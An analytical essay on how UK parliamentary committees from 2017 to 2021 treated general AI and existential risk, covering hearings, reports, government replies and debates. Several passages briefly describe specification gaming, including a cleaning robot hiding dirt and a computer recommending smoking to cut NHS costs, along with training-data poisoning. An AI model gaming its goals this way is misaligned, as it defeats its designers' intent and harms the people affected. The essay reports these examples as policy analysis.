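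Others who submitted evidence disagreed. Wooldridge wrote that there had been essentially no progress towards general AI. Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, and John Naughton, a professor who writes about technology, thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from more immediate problems.

DeepMind, which probably knew more than any other company about trying to build general AI, does not appear in the list of sessions at the front of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Peers visited its London offices on 13 September, before the hearings began, instead of questioning it in public as they did Dyson, which makes vacuum cleaners, and Ocado, an online grocer.

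### Nick Bostrom at the first hearing

UK Parliament's *Do we know enough about AI?* (2017) announced the first session, on 10 October, as a discussion of the "big picture" issues. It began at 3.45pm, and Lord Clement-Jones, the chairman, told the witnesses it had to end at 4.45. Twelve peers shared the hour with three witnesses. One of the witnesses, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, was finishing a review of AI for the Government and could not yet discuss its contents.

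Clement-Jones first asked about the biggest opportunities and risks of AI "over the coming decade". This time frame excluded most of what Bostrom was known for. Bostrom replied that AI research might help explain how the human brain works, that companies such as Google and Facebook could use it to improve their search results and advertisements, and that self-driving cars might start to affect society. He then mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance, including the facial recognition that China was introducing to monitor the public. Hall remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative". The trade publication AI Business, however, reported that all three academics were ecstatic about what AI could do for the British economy.

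Asked about the limits of AI, Bostrom said it was good at recognising patterns but had very little ability to reason, use common sense or truly understand concepts and language. He said it was an open question how far researchers would solve these problems within ten years.

Nobody on the panel gave a date or a probability for general AI. In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, from Bostrom's institute, had told MPs there might be a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2020s. Clement-Jones had asked about the decade to 2027, so this forecast was relevant even to his narrow question, but no peer asked whether Bostrom agreed with it.

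Bostrom was more cautious than his fellow witnesses about the near term. He doubted that automation would be the main cause of job losses over the next ten years, and thought that offshoring, or the loss of shops to Amazon, might matter more. Wooldridge said he was "more bullish than Nick" about driverless cars. He said that the technology was "solved" and that such cars would be the norm within 20 years.

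Bostrom came closest to discussing superintelligence, his usual subject, when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. He agreed with Wooldridge, who opposed a general law on AI. He added that many researchers wanted their work to do good, and that this mattered especially given the longer term and the "more radical visions" of success in AI. He thought people could perhaps already start committing to the idea that the transition to machine intelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one company or country. He said this had no relevance to existing AI systems and that he was not proposing a law for the following year.

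This point concerns sharing the benefits, and it assumes that people will still be in charge when those benefits arrive. A peer who had not read *Superintelligence* could not have learned from this point that the machine itself might be the danger. Nobody asked Bostrom what the radical visions were. Viscount Ridley was well placed to ask, since he had been flown to Mexico the year before to debate with Bostrom, as he declared. One of his questions was how Britain compared with Canada.

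Ridley read out the passage about the common good from the institute's written evidence. He compared the idea to the Warnock inquiry, which he said had let Britain tell scientists that it had settled the ethics of embryo research and invite them to come and work. Bostrom answered "Not exactly", because he did not think that anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. He was now a little more doubtful about the comparison than his institute had been in 2016, when it joined others in proposing a Warnock-style commission. But he thought Britain could still "occupy the moral high ground". He said that many of the best researchers wanted to work for responsible employers, so a country with a good reputation on safety and ethics would also make better technical progress.

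Bostrom didn't explain why he left out his main argument. He may simply have been answering the questions he was asked in a crowded hour. He may also have judged that ministers could act on advice to lead in ethics but not on a warning about extinction. If so, his approach may have had some success. The first of the committee's five principles was that AI should be developed for "the common good and benefit of humanity". This is close to Bostrom's wording, but the phrase is too common to prove that the peers took it from him.

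His reticence also makes it harder to blame the committee for what it later wrote. The committee had the Cambridge submission, and the book was on sale, but peers might reasonably conclude that an argument isn't urgent when its best-known advocate appears at a hearing and doesn't make it.

### Wooldridge's answer on general AI

The only sustained discussion of general AI at the hearing started with a question from Ridley. Hall had said that the new systems learn from data instead of relying on human experts for their knowledge. Ridley suggested that in this sense they could learn anything, and asked how this fitted with Wooldridge's written claim that there had been essentially no progress in general AI.

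Wooldridge told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that general AI was "the big dream" of conscious, self-aware machines like those in Hollywood films. He said, "possibly provocatively", that there had not really been any substantial progress towards it, and that it was the kind of thing to discuss over a pint of beer. He also said that researchers were "beginning to get there with better ideas about the brain". He thought general AI was not in sight, but not impossible.

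This answer confuses a machine that can do almost any intellectual task with a machine that is conscious. Somebody might build the first without the second. A program that could run a company, write its software and negotiate its contracts would be general in the sense that matters to employers, and in the sense that worried Bostrom, even if it felt nothing.

Wooldridge's second reason did not depend on consciousness. He said that all the recent progress had been on narrow tasks, such as recognising faces, for which programmers could supply many examples of right and wrong answers. Michael Osborne had told MPs much the same in 2016. This supports the view that the methods available in 2017 were limited, but it is weaker evidence about how soon researchers might find methods without those limits.

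Lord Giddens, the sociologist, wanted to know whether the obstacle was merely slow progress or something deeper. He cited the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", which imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to find the right symbols to pass back. To those outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside does not. Searle concluded that a computer, which also handles symbols according to rules, does not understand anything merely because it runs the right program. Giddens thought that mastering meaning required knowledge of human society gained by living in it, and said he did not see how AI could ever reach that point.

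Wooldridge called this "not a small question" and suggested that Bostrom might comment. Bostrom said that in older AI programs, the letter A could stand for "apple" and the program could draw logical conclusions about A, but it did not know what an apple was and could not recognise one. Newer programs learn what an apple looks like from many pictures. If engineers connect such a program to a robot, the same internal representation can guide the robot's hand as it picks up an apple.

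The reply answers part of Giddens's objection, since the symbol is now connected to something in the world, unlike the symbols in Searle's rule book. But recognising an apple requires much less than understanding why people bring apples to a teacher, or having the other social knowledge Giddens had in mind, and Bostrom did not claim otherwise.

Searle's argument is also about whether a machine understands, not what it can do. If the slips of paper leaving the room were instructions to a bank, the bank would transfer the money whether or not the person inside knew what the symbols meant. Giddens said his question mattered for how far AI would intrude into job markets, but an employer who replaces a translator with software wants accurate translations and may not care whether the software understands them. Nobody at the hearing raised this point, and Lord Levene moved the discussion on to whether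 human evolution would make such systems easier to understand.

Bostrom cautioned Levene against exaggerating what existing AI could do. He said that people who see a robot perform one task often wrongly assume it can do everything else that a person with that skill could do. A machine may have only some of the abilities that usually occur together in humans.

Soon after the hearing, Wooldridge described it for his department's magazine in *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*. He wrote that he had aimed to be enthusiastic but measured and "to dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating". He thought conscious machines were not imminent and saw no path to them. His main concerns for the short to medium term were unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons. He was annoyed that some press reports portrayed him as an uncritical supporter of AI, a portrayal he found hard to see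 in the transcript.

He also wrote that dire predictions by prominent commentators, whose ideas he wanted to dispel, had done as much as any scientific advance to increase public interest in AI.

### How the peers set general AI aside

At the start of its report, in paragraph 14, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence defined artificial general intelligence as a machine that can think, "or at least simulate convincingly", all the intellectual capacities of a human being, and potentially surpass them. The peers did not dismiss the idea as impossible, and they did not require the machine to be conscious, since a convincing simulation would be enough.

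In paragraph 16, the Lords said they had limited the report mainly to narrow AI because it had seen "so much progress in recent years" and was likely to have the greatest effect on people's lives. They said there had been "little to no progress" on general AI, citing only Wooldridge's written submission.

The peers had therefore turned one researcher's opinion into a statement of fact. At the hearing, Wooldridge had called it possibly provocative and said he was talking about conscious machines. In their report, the peers left out his qualifications and used his opinion to support a conclusion about machines that need not be conscious. They did not mention in this passage that Bostrom had sat on the same panel, or that other researchers might disagree.

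The Lords also gave no period for the prediction about people's lives. It was very probably right over ten years, the period Clement-Jones had asked the witnesses about, but nobody could be so confident over fifty. The MPs had at least written in 2016 that people still disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible.

The committee ended its short history of AI by advising "a note of caution", because the current excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely (paragraph 31). That was fair, though the committee also expected interest and investment to persist this time because AI was already in commercial products. In paragraph 30, it attributed the recent progress to more data, more computing power and better algorithms, but did not consider there whether these might bring general AI closer.

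The summary mentions superintelligence by name, alongside the end of work. The peers wrote that they had "discussed" both prospects but believed that the real opportunities and risks of AI were more mundane. The sentence gives no reason for this belief. They then argued that the public and policymakers have a responsibility to understand what AI can and cannot do, and the paragraph ends by recommending the voluntary scheme for informing consumers, which is unrelated to superintelligence. None of these passages leads to a recommendation about general AI.

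Within days, The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank for business founders, published a post called *Artificial Intelligence?* that objected mainly to what the peers had left out. The post quotes the passage from the summary, asks sarcastically what sort of "fantasist" would fear superintelligent machines, and names Stephen Hawking, who had died the month before. His example shows that the fear was not confined to people who knew no science, though he was a physicist rather than an AI researcher, and citing him does not establish that the fear was justified.

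### Films, headlines and public opinion

After hearing from Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge, the committee spent its second session that afternoon on media coverage of AI. The witnesses were Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times, Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC and Andrew Orlowski of The Register, a technology news site. O'Connor told the peers that an article with robots or artificial intelligence in its headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. AI Business reported that she wanted the press to get into the "nuts and bolts" of what was really happening, and that Orlowski raised the ethics of exploiting people's data.

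The peers discussed this subject in the first part of their second chapter. In paragraph 39 they wrote that popular culture was "light-years away" from the reality of AI. They thought a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions", or a clever disembodied voice.

In paragraph 43 of its report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said that many AI researchers, and witnesses connected with AI development, thought the public had an unduly negative view of AI. They mostly blamed Hollywood and inaccurate, sensationalist reporting. They said these portrayals frightened people and drew attention to remote threats, such as "superintelligent" general AI, and away from more immediate ones. The committee cited Naughton and Walsh for the point about distraction.

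The peers presented all this as the opinion of witnesses, not as their own finding. But the paragraph presents superintelligence as an example of the worries people get from watching too many films, which affects how a reader understands the researchers' concern. It does not mention that Bostrom's argument requires neither a robot nor a murderous intention, or that Stuart Russell, who had co-written the newspaper article with Hawking, was an AI researcher.

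The worried scientists were partly responsible for the confusion. They tied their 2014 article to the release of the film *Transcendence*, which got it noticed but also linked their argument with Hollywood. At the hearing, Wooldridge, rather than one of the peers, brought Hollywood into the discussion of general AI.

The evidence that the public was too frightened was also fairly weak. The Royal Society had told the committee that people in its study took "a broadly pragmatic approach" to machine learning. They wanted to know who was using it, who would benefit, whether it was necessary and whether a human was involved. These are sensible questions, and they don't suggest that films had terrified the people asking them. A survey for the society found that 89% of people had heard of at least one of eight uses of machine learning, but only 9% had heard the term itself. This shows that people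 knew little about how the technology worked, but not that they feared superintelligence or that such a fear had made them neglect anything else.

Some of the witnesses who complained about negative coverage had a financial interest in the matter, though their complaints might still have been correct. In paragraph 44 the peers explained that they wanted the public to hear a more positive account because they feared AI might meet the same hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s and 2000s. Companies had failed to show individual shoppers what they would gain from the crops, and people decided that the benefits would go mainly to large corporations. An AI company could lose a great deal of money if the public turned against AI in the same way.

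The committee heard from critics of the industry. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič wrote that scientists themselves exaggerated AI's potential in order to win prestigious research grants. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought researchers were ultimately responsible for clarity. David Edgerton, a historian of technology at King's College London, told the peers not to assume that stories about AI will reflect what happens. His advice applies equally to stories of catastrophe and to confident denials that one is coming.

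In paragraph 50 the committee concluded that media coverage was extensive and important but occasionally sensationalist. It said the Government should build public trust in how to use AI and "explain the risks", rather than interfere with how journalists report on AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it. This recommendation was better than what some witnesses had wanted, although the peers did not specify which risks they meant.

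### The same institutes on criminal misuse

The committee treated evidence about deliberate misuse differently, even when it came from the same institutes. The committee's report opens with an imaginary day in which a person receives a fake email, apparently from their partner, asking for their bank details. The email copies the partner's style so well that the person hesitates before deleting it. A footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 academic and industry experts. The organisations behind it included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI.

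That report came out in February 2018, after the committee's hearings had ended. According to the footnote, the committee consulted it online on 1 March, and sent its own report to be printed on 13 March. The committee was evidently willing to add late evidence from institutes that studied existential risk, at least when it concerned email fraud.

On 28 November the peers had questioned two cybersecurity specialists, Chris Hankin of Imperial College London and Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute. Hankin said AI was used in the field mainly for defence. Programs learn what normal traffic on a company's network looks like and raise an alarm when something unusual happens, although they still raise too many false alarms. Briers said he had seen no evidence in his years in industry of attackers using AI software against company networks. He didn't count WannaCry, the computer virus the chairman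 had mentioned, as AI in any meaningful sense.

Briers nevertheless expected this to change within five to ten years. He thought states would be the first to develop AI weapons for cyberattacks and that others would have them in about ten years, because attacks that only states could carry out a decade earlier had since spread to others. Hankin agreed and said one reason was that ordinary programming languages already came with ready-made machine learning tools, so an attacker would not need to understand the technology very deeply.

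Ridley was sceptical. He recalled "blood-curdling presentations" 10 or 15 years earlier in which experts had warned that viruses would soon make computing impossible. That had not happened, and he asked whether there was a lesson in it or whether he was being too optimistic. Briers drew a different lesson. He said the disaster had been avoided partly because the Government had pushed industries to improve their security and companies such as Apple had repaired their systems, which suggests that a warning can look exaggerated afterwards because people acted on it.

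Briers was therefore forecasting a kind of attack he had never seen, five to ten years ahead. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took the subject seriously enough to make several recommendations. It asked research funders to make applicants think about misuse, and it asked the Cabinet Office to consider AI in its cybersecurity strategy. It also called for more research on protecting datasets from sabotage, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. For example, if an attacker relabelled enough photographs of stop signs, a driverless car might learn to drive past the signs.

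The difference probably had other causes besides distance in time. Briers could describe each step between existing crimes and the ones he expected, and he had a precedent for how such weapons spread. The peers could also consult the National Cyber Security Centre, which gave them a private briefing, and the Cabinet Office was already writing a strategy. General AI had no such precedent and no comparable public body to study it. At the hearing, Bostrom had offered a long-term vision but no specific task for a minister.

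The institutes had made a proposal to MPs in 2016, when Cotton-Barratt asked for government support for research on the eventual effects of AI and on keeping machines in line with human interests. A research council could have funded this work without deciding when general AI would arrive. The peers' recommendation on research funding might cover some of it, since it calls for applicants to show awareness of "the implications of their research" as well as of how others might misuse it. But the preceding sentence in the summary mentions only ethical implications and malicious purposes, so an applicant could easily conclude that the recommendation didn't cover harm caused by a machine without anyone's malice.

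The table sets out the main claims and what became of them.

| Claim | Who made it | Who disputed or questioned it | What the committee did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There has been little to no progress towards general AI | Wooldridge | Ridley asked how it fitted with machines that learn from data | Stated it as fact in paragraph 16 and limited the report mainly to narrow AI |
| AI may never be able to master meaning | Lord Giddens, citing Searle | Bostrom, in part, with the example of apples | Did not use it when defining general AI in paragraph 14 |
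| Future advances in AI could pose catastrophic risk | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Walsh and Naughton thought superintelligence a distraction | Mentioned superintelligent machines in the summary and called the real risks more mundane |
| Attention to superintelligence distracts from immediate problems | Walsh and Naughton | No opposing view in paragraph 43 | Reported it as the view of witnesses, beside complaints about films and the press |
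| Advanced AI should benefit all of humanity | Bostrom | Nobody at the hearing | Used similar words in its first principle |
| Criminals will use AI in cyberattacks | Briers and Hankin | Ridley recalled earlier warnings that had not come true | Made recommendations on research funding, cybersecurity strategy and data sabotage |

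## The Government's reply to the Lords and the follow-up report of 2020

The Lords committee made 74 recommendations in April 2018, none of them about general AI. Ministers did not mention the subject in their reply, and had no need to, because they usually respond to a report one recommendation at a time.

The two ministers who sent the reply, Gyimah and James (2018), called the Lords' report timely and well informed in their covering letter. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy presented the full reply to Parliament as *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). Each recommendation appears directly above its answer, so readers can easily see where an answer does not address the recommendation.

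### The reply of June 2018

The Ministry of Defence gave the clearest refusal. The peers had asked for a new definition of autonomous weapons within eight months, and the ministry replied that it had "no plans to change the definition". It noted that a United Nations group of government experts had not agreed on one, and promised to keep attending the group's meetings. It did not respond to the peers' argument that the British definition was itself making agreement harder.

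The Government agreed that existing regulators should deal with AI, without a general AI law. It promised £10 million to help regulators try new approaches, and a ministerial working group to look for rules that needed to change. The peers had also wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators had enough money for the extra work, but the Government did not say whether it would request this advice.

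The Government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal for an AI code. The peers wanted the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to draw up a code for every industry "with a degree of urgency". BEIS replied that some ethical themes were emerging, that many of them were not new, and that the Centre would choose its projects after a public consultation. The reply does not discuss the five principles. The same two paragraphs reappear word for word a few pages later, in a joint answer to nine recommendations that involved the Centre. These included guidance on intelligible AI, advice to researchers on misuse, and a search for gaps in regulation. The Government admitted there that it had answered the nine only in part or left them out, and explained that it was still setting up the Centre.

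The peers had also asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The Government responded by listing its new AI bodies and the money in its AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry worth up to £0.95 billion. It did not mention a summit, and none was held by the deadline.

The committee wanted the Law Commission to examine as soon as possible whether existing law on liability was adequate for harm caused by systems that learn. The Government said its three new AI bodies would consider the matter and involve the Law Commission "as appropriate". It added that somebody should take remedial action when errors harm people, but did not answer the committee's question about who should act or pay.

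The reply on data was more favourable. Ministers said that they would consider how to represent people whose records are in a data trust, and that such trusts might help small firms pool data and compete with large ones. The Competition and Markets Authority was hiring data scientists to study how companies use algorithms. The committee had asked for a review of data monopolies, but the authority promised only to explore where it could be most useful.

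The biggest disagreement was over systems that nobody can explain. The committee thought some uses of deep learning should be delayed until the systems could produce a full explanation of their decisions. The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients good care. It preferred partial explanations, such as counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result. For example, a patient might learn that the software would not have recommended surgery if her tumour had been two millimetres smaller. That could help her decide whether to have the operation, but it does little to solve the problem of verification that had worried MPs in 2016.

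The table gives the replies to some of the committee's other requests.

| What the committee asked for | What the Government replied |
|---|---|
| An AI growth fund within the British Business Bank's £2.5 billion investment fund | Refused, because the fund did not favour any sector |
| A competition for tools that test training data for bias, open by spring 2019 | Recognised the problem, but did not mention a competition |
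| A framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018 | Said that work was under way, but gave no date |
| A scheme to tell consumers when AI makes significant decisions | Left it to individual businesses for the time being, and promised to raise it with the AI Council |
| A duty on applicants for research money to consider misuse | Agreed, and said that existing ethical checks would take account of it |
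| A named Cabinet member in charge of AI policy | Gave no answer, and wrote about the Alan Turing Institute instead |
| An annual progress report to Parliament | Made no commitment |

The reply does not mention general AI, superintelligence or existential risk. The best opportunity to do so was in response to the committee's first recommendation, that the Government should build public trust, "explain the risks" and not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI. BEIS answered that it was working towards "a more constructive narrative around AI". It promised to base debate on evidence and to be open to public scrutiny, but did not name any risk it intended to explain.

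### The Lords debate of November 2018

Twenty-two peers spoke when the House debated the report on 19 November, and 14 of them had not sat on the committee. Lord Clement-Jones gave the Government a "mixed scorecard", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. He welcomed the new bodies and the retraining plans, but called the Ministry of Defence's reliance on its own definition deeply worrying. Lord Stevenson, for Labour, complained that ministers said they broadly accepted the committee's principles but had done very little to act on them.

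That day PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords, had opened by contrasting Elon Musk, who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, with Mark Zuckerberg, who was excited by its progress. Clement-Jones drew a similar contrast in the chamber. He said the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" but did not side with the blind optimists either, because its evidence suggested that the risks could be avoided or reduced.

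This is a reasonable summary of the evidence on bias, privacy and jobs. But the committee had heard very little about whether people could control a general AI, so it had no good basis for saying that this risk was avoidable. Musk's gloominess was no reason to take a position halfway between his and Zuckerberg's, because whether he was right depends on facts about the technology.

Two members of the committee explained why they were not worried about general AI. The Bishop of Oxford said that when he first engaged with the subject, conscious machines, killer robots and general AI had kept him awake at night. He had come to think these risks were "probably more than a generation away", and during the inquiry the present uses of AI kept him awake instead. If a generation is about 25 years, he expected general AI some time after the early 2040s. The surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt had described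 to MPs gave even odds of general AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, so the bishop may not have disagreed with them much about timing. He did draw a different conclusion about what deserved attention in 2018.

Lord Giddens went further, saying that the committee was right that progress in deep learning was not progress towards general AI, and that general AI would never happen, for "good logical reasons" that he did not specify. Earlier in the speech he had praised DeepMind for aiming to "solve intelligence" by mimicking some of the brain's basic capacities, and later he said that people would be in real trouble if weapons escaped direct human control. He evidently thought that machines could become dangerous without having general intelligence.

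Lord Reid, a former defence secretary who had not been on the committee, gave the best account of the control problem. He described "specification gaming", in which a learning system solves the problem it was given in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that hides dirt from its own camera would be an example. Reid expected driverless cars to develop bad behaviour from the goals people gave them. He also said, according to Parallel Parliament, that expressing an idea such as "the public good" in a machine's goals was far harder than making the machine intelligent. This is the alignment problem, though he didn't use the term. He allowed that machines might one day be more intelligent than people.

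Reid wanted a legal remedy, in which records would link each system's specification, code and testing to the people responsible for them, much as an auditor signs a company's accounts. This would give companies a strong reason to test carefully. Like Rob Buckingham's advice to MPs to test first and regulate later, this approach works better for driverless cars than for failures that nobody can reverse.

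The Earl of Erroll gave the example of the Government asking a computer without empathy to solve the funding problems of the NHS. Because smokers pay a lot of tax, weigh less and die before they need expensive care in old age, the computer recommends that more people smoke. Erroll left his listeners to decide whether this was sociopathic or merely logical. The recommendation does answer the request, which was about money and did not mention keeping people alive. Erroll also warned that the more control people hand over to machines, the more likely they are to find the machines gaming the system.

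Neither peer connected these points to extinction, and the word "existential" came up only in the name of the Cambridge centre. The centre's co-founder, Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, also spoke, mostly about privacy, jobs, cybercrime and the need for better-paid carers. Near the end he said that computers learn quickly from millions of games or images, but that learning about human behaviour means watching real people, which is very slow for a machine. If machines ever overcame this barrier, he said, their faster thoughts "could then give them advantages over us". He added that perhaps they never would, and that experts disagreed about how fast the field was moving.

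Rees devoted one sentence to long-term risk and did not say what the advantages might lead to. Lord Brooke, who had read an outline of Rees's work on the future prospects for humanity, remarked that he "did not say a great deal on that today". Rees, like Bostrom a year earlier, was the person in the room best placed to discuss long-term risk but chose to talk mainly about the near future.

Lord Browne, who also had links with the Cambridge centre, spoke only about autonomous weapons. The UN experts had met again in August and had mainly agreed to meet again the following year. He told the minister that the experts' discussion would never end, and asked for a full parliamentary inquiry into military AI, which the committee had said the subject deserved. A Lords committee eventually held one and reported in December 2023, according to the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon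 Systems Committee*.

Several peers asked about a promise Google had broken. Lord Hollick said that when the committee visited DeepMind, its members heard that Google had undertaken to keep the company's healthcare business within DeepMind and in London. The week before the debate, Google had absorbed that business, and DeepMind was closing the independent panel that reviewed it. The episode concerned medical records, but it is also some evidence that a technology company's voluntary assurances are unreliable once its owner's plans change.

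Lord Henley's reply for the Government, as Parallel Parliament records it, did not address the DeepMind promise, affirm the five principles as the bishop had asked, or mention general AI. On weapons, he said only that the Government was continuing to engage and that he did not want to go much further. He did say that the country should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities" over the next 20 or 30 years. His examples were about skills, investment and data, and he recalled an early law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. He thought the Government's response deserved five or six out of ten, or perhaps a little more.

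### The follow-up inquiry of 2020

At the end of the debate, Clement-Jones hoped that the House would return to AI, perhaps through one of its permanent committees. It did so through the Liaison Committee, which now followed up the work of dissolved committees. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020) gives 30 September 2020 as the start of the follow-up and 18 December as the date of the report. The follow-up therefore took 79 days, while the original committee had taken nine and a half months. That was enough time to check on old recommendations, but it left little time to reopen a question on which the first committee had recommended nothing.

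According to Stevens & Bolton's *House of Lords liaison committee report on AI published*, a law firm's summary, the Liaison Committee noted changes since 2018, including the use of facial recognition by some police forces and new AI projects prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic. The committee thought the wider use of AI was hugely beneficial but created risks for personal data. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) gives the committee's two main conclusions: the Government should coordinate its AI policy better, and it should move from deciding what the ethics are to putting them into practice.

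*Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from DCMS, the department for digital policy, printed 17 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations alongside the Government's answers. On public trust, the committee said that ministers underestimated how well people understood where others should and should not use their data. It wanted the Government to actively explain how people's data was used, and complained that work on data trusts was too slow.

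In 2020 the committee recast the 2018 AI code as national standards. It asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish two frameworks, one for developing AI ethically and one for policymakers and businesses that use it. This was more practical than five principles, because a developer and a hospital manager make different decisions. The committee named prejudice and bias as issues for the first framework, but did not mention checking whether a system that learns still does what its makers intended.

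The committee again preferred existing regulators to a general AI law because it thought policymakers first needed to understand the risks better. The law firm CMS, which had criticised the 2018 report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took this to mean that Britain, unlike the European Union, would not have separate AI regulation for now. Understanding the risks first is sensible if somebody has the job of studying them. The committee wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to train other regulators' staff in the ethical use of public data and AI systems by July 2021, but this course would probably have taught them little about systems more capable than those already in use.

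The committee found "no clear sense" of how AI would affect jobs, and wanted the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the skills they lacked. It also asked for a Chief Data Officer to promote the safe use of AI and data across the public service, and warned that new immigration rules must not put researchers off coming to Britain.

The committee commended the Government for setting up "a considered range of bodies". The Centre advised on ethics, the AI Council brought together people from industry, universities and the public sector, and the Office for AI worked across government and served as the Council's secretariat. But the committee thought that nobody at the top was directing them. In 2018 the peers had asked which Cabinet member was in charge, and the Government had replied about the Alan Turing Institute instead. The committee now asked for a Cabinet committee on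 AI and data, whose first task would be to commission a five-year strategy. The strategy would consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

### General AI and GPT-3 in 2020

None of the 17 conclusions mentions general AI, superintelligence or existential risk. The Liaison Committee was checking on the 2018 committee's recommendations, which did not cover these subjects. The House also had a new committee on national risk planning at about the same time, which was a more natural place to raise extreme risks.

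Even so, the peers had a new reason to revisit what they had written about general AI. In mid-2020 the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It could translate, answer questions, summarise articles and write simple code without separate training for each task, often after seeing only a few examples. It also made things up and failed at easy reasoning problems, and few people would have called it general AI. But the committee had limited its 2018 report mainly to narrow AI, and GPT-3 could do too many different tasks to fit that description well.

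GPT-3 was also relevant to Rees's argument in the debate that machines would struggle to learn about people because they would have to watch them at human speed. It had learned from what people had already written, which a computer can process very quickly. This did not prove Rees wrong, because reading about people is not the same as living among them, but it showed that machines could learn some things about people faster than he had suggested. GPT-3 does not appear in the 17 conclusions or in the Government's answers to them.

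### The reply of February 2021 and the last debate

Ministers presented their reply to Parliament on 22 February 2021, a few days after the two-month target, according to DCMS. They addressed it to Clement-Jones and attributed the follow-up report to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had dissolved in 2018.

The Government's weakest answer was about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In 2018 it had put off nine recommendations because it was still setting the Centre up. More than two and a half years later, it told the peers it was "considering what the Centre for Data Ethics' future functions should be". It gave the same answer to the request for national ethical standards and to part of the request on regulators. By then the Centre had done useful work, including a report on bias in algorithms, but ministers had not answered that report either.

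The Government did not agree to a Cabinet committee. It explained that two departments shared responsibility for AI policy while the Cabinet Office dealt with the use of AI in government, and it presented this division as an advantage. It said it was considering a national strategy, which the AI Council had also recommended in its "roadmap". Instead of a Chief Data Officer, it pointed to three new senior appointments in digital government. A group of regulators would discuss the training course, but it was undecided whether the course would go ahead.

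The committee had said there was no clear sense of AI's effect on jobs. DCMS quoted an optimistic World Economic Forum forecast that automation and AI would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 and create 133 million. One forecast does not make the effect clear, and because most of that period had passed by February 2021, figures on what had actually happened would have been more useful.

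The Government changed its position most on weapons, where it had been most stubborn. The Ministry of Defence had adopted NATO's definitions. NATO defines an automated system much as the ministry had, but it calls a system autonomous if the system decides how to reach its goals from what it has learned and from changing circumstances, and may act unpredictably. Unlike the ministry's old definition, NATO's does not require the system to understand its commanders' intentions. A drone that had learned to recognise tanks from photographs fitted neither of the old categories, but would probably count as autonomous under NATO's definition.

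However, these definitions cover every kind of military system, and the ministry said it had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. It argued that there was no international standard to adopt, but the table in DCMS's reply weakens this argument. The United States, the Non-Aligned Movement and the International Committee of the Red Cross all define such a weapon, in slightly different words, as one that selects and attacks targets without a person intervening or directly controlling it. Of the four examples given, only France uses a much narrower definition. Britain could have joined the other three. Having no definition protected it from the criticism that its definition was eccentric, but also let it avoid saying which weapons it would refuse to build.

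The reply mentions the Future of Humanity Institute once, for its work on immigration. The institute's researchers had helped to survey where leading AI scientists wanted to work, and 35% had chosen the UK, second to the United States with 58%. Ministers cited this as a sign that their policies were attracting talent. Nobody had asked them about the institute's work on the control of advanced AI.

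Peers debated the follow-up report on 25 May 2022, 17 months after its publication and six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The debate took place in Grand Committee, which meets outside the main chamber. Clement-Jones moved the motion and began with the pace of AI development in Britain and abroad (Hansard, 2022). Holmes, who had served on the original committee, wrote afterwards that investment in AI had grown significantly between the two reports and that companies were using the technology in farming, healthcare, finance and retail. Parliament's record of the follow-up inquiry ends on the day of the debate.

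## How later committees returned to the question, 2021–2026

Less than a month after the Liaison Committee published its follow-up report, a new Lords committee questioned the Cambridge institutes about extreme risks. Two years later, a researcher explained to MPs how advanced AI might kill everyone. In 2024 another group of peers gave a view on how soon that could happen, and by the end of the year a minister had promised a law.

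### Extreme risks and national planning, 2021

The Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning was studying how Britain prepares for all kinds of emergencies. Its members included Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee, and Lord Rees and Lord Browne, who had both spoken in the 2018 debate. Browne declared that he was a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

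*Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records a session on technology held on 13 January by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. Two of the four witnesses, Simon Beard of the existential risk centre and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre, had written to the AI committee in 2017. Lord O'Shaughnessy asked them which technological risks were missing from the national risk assessment, the Government's classified list of emergencies it should plan for.

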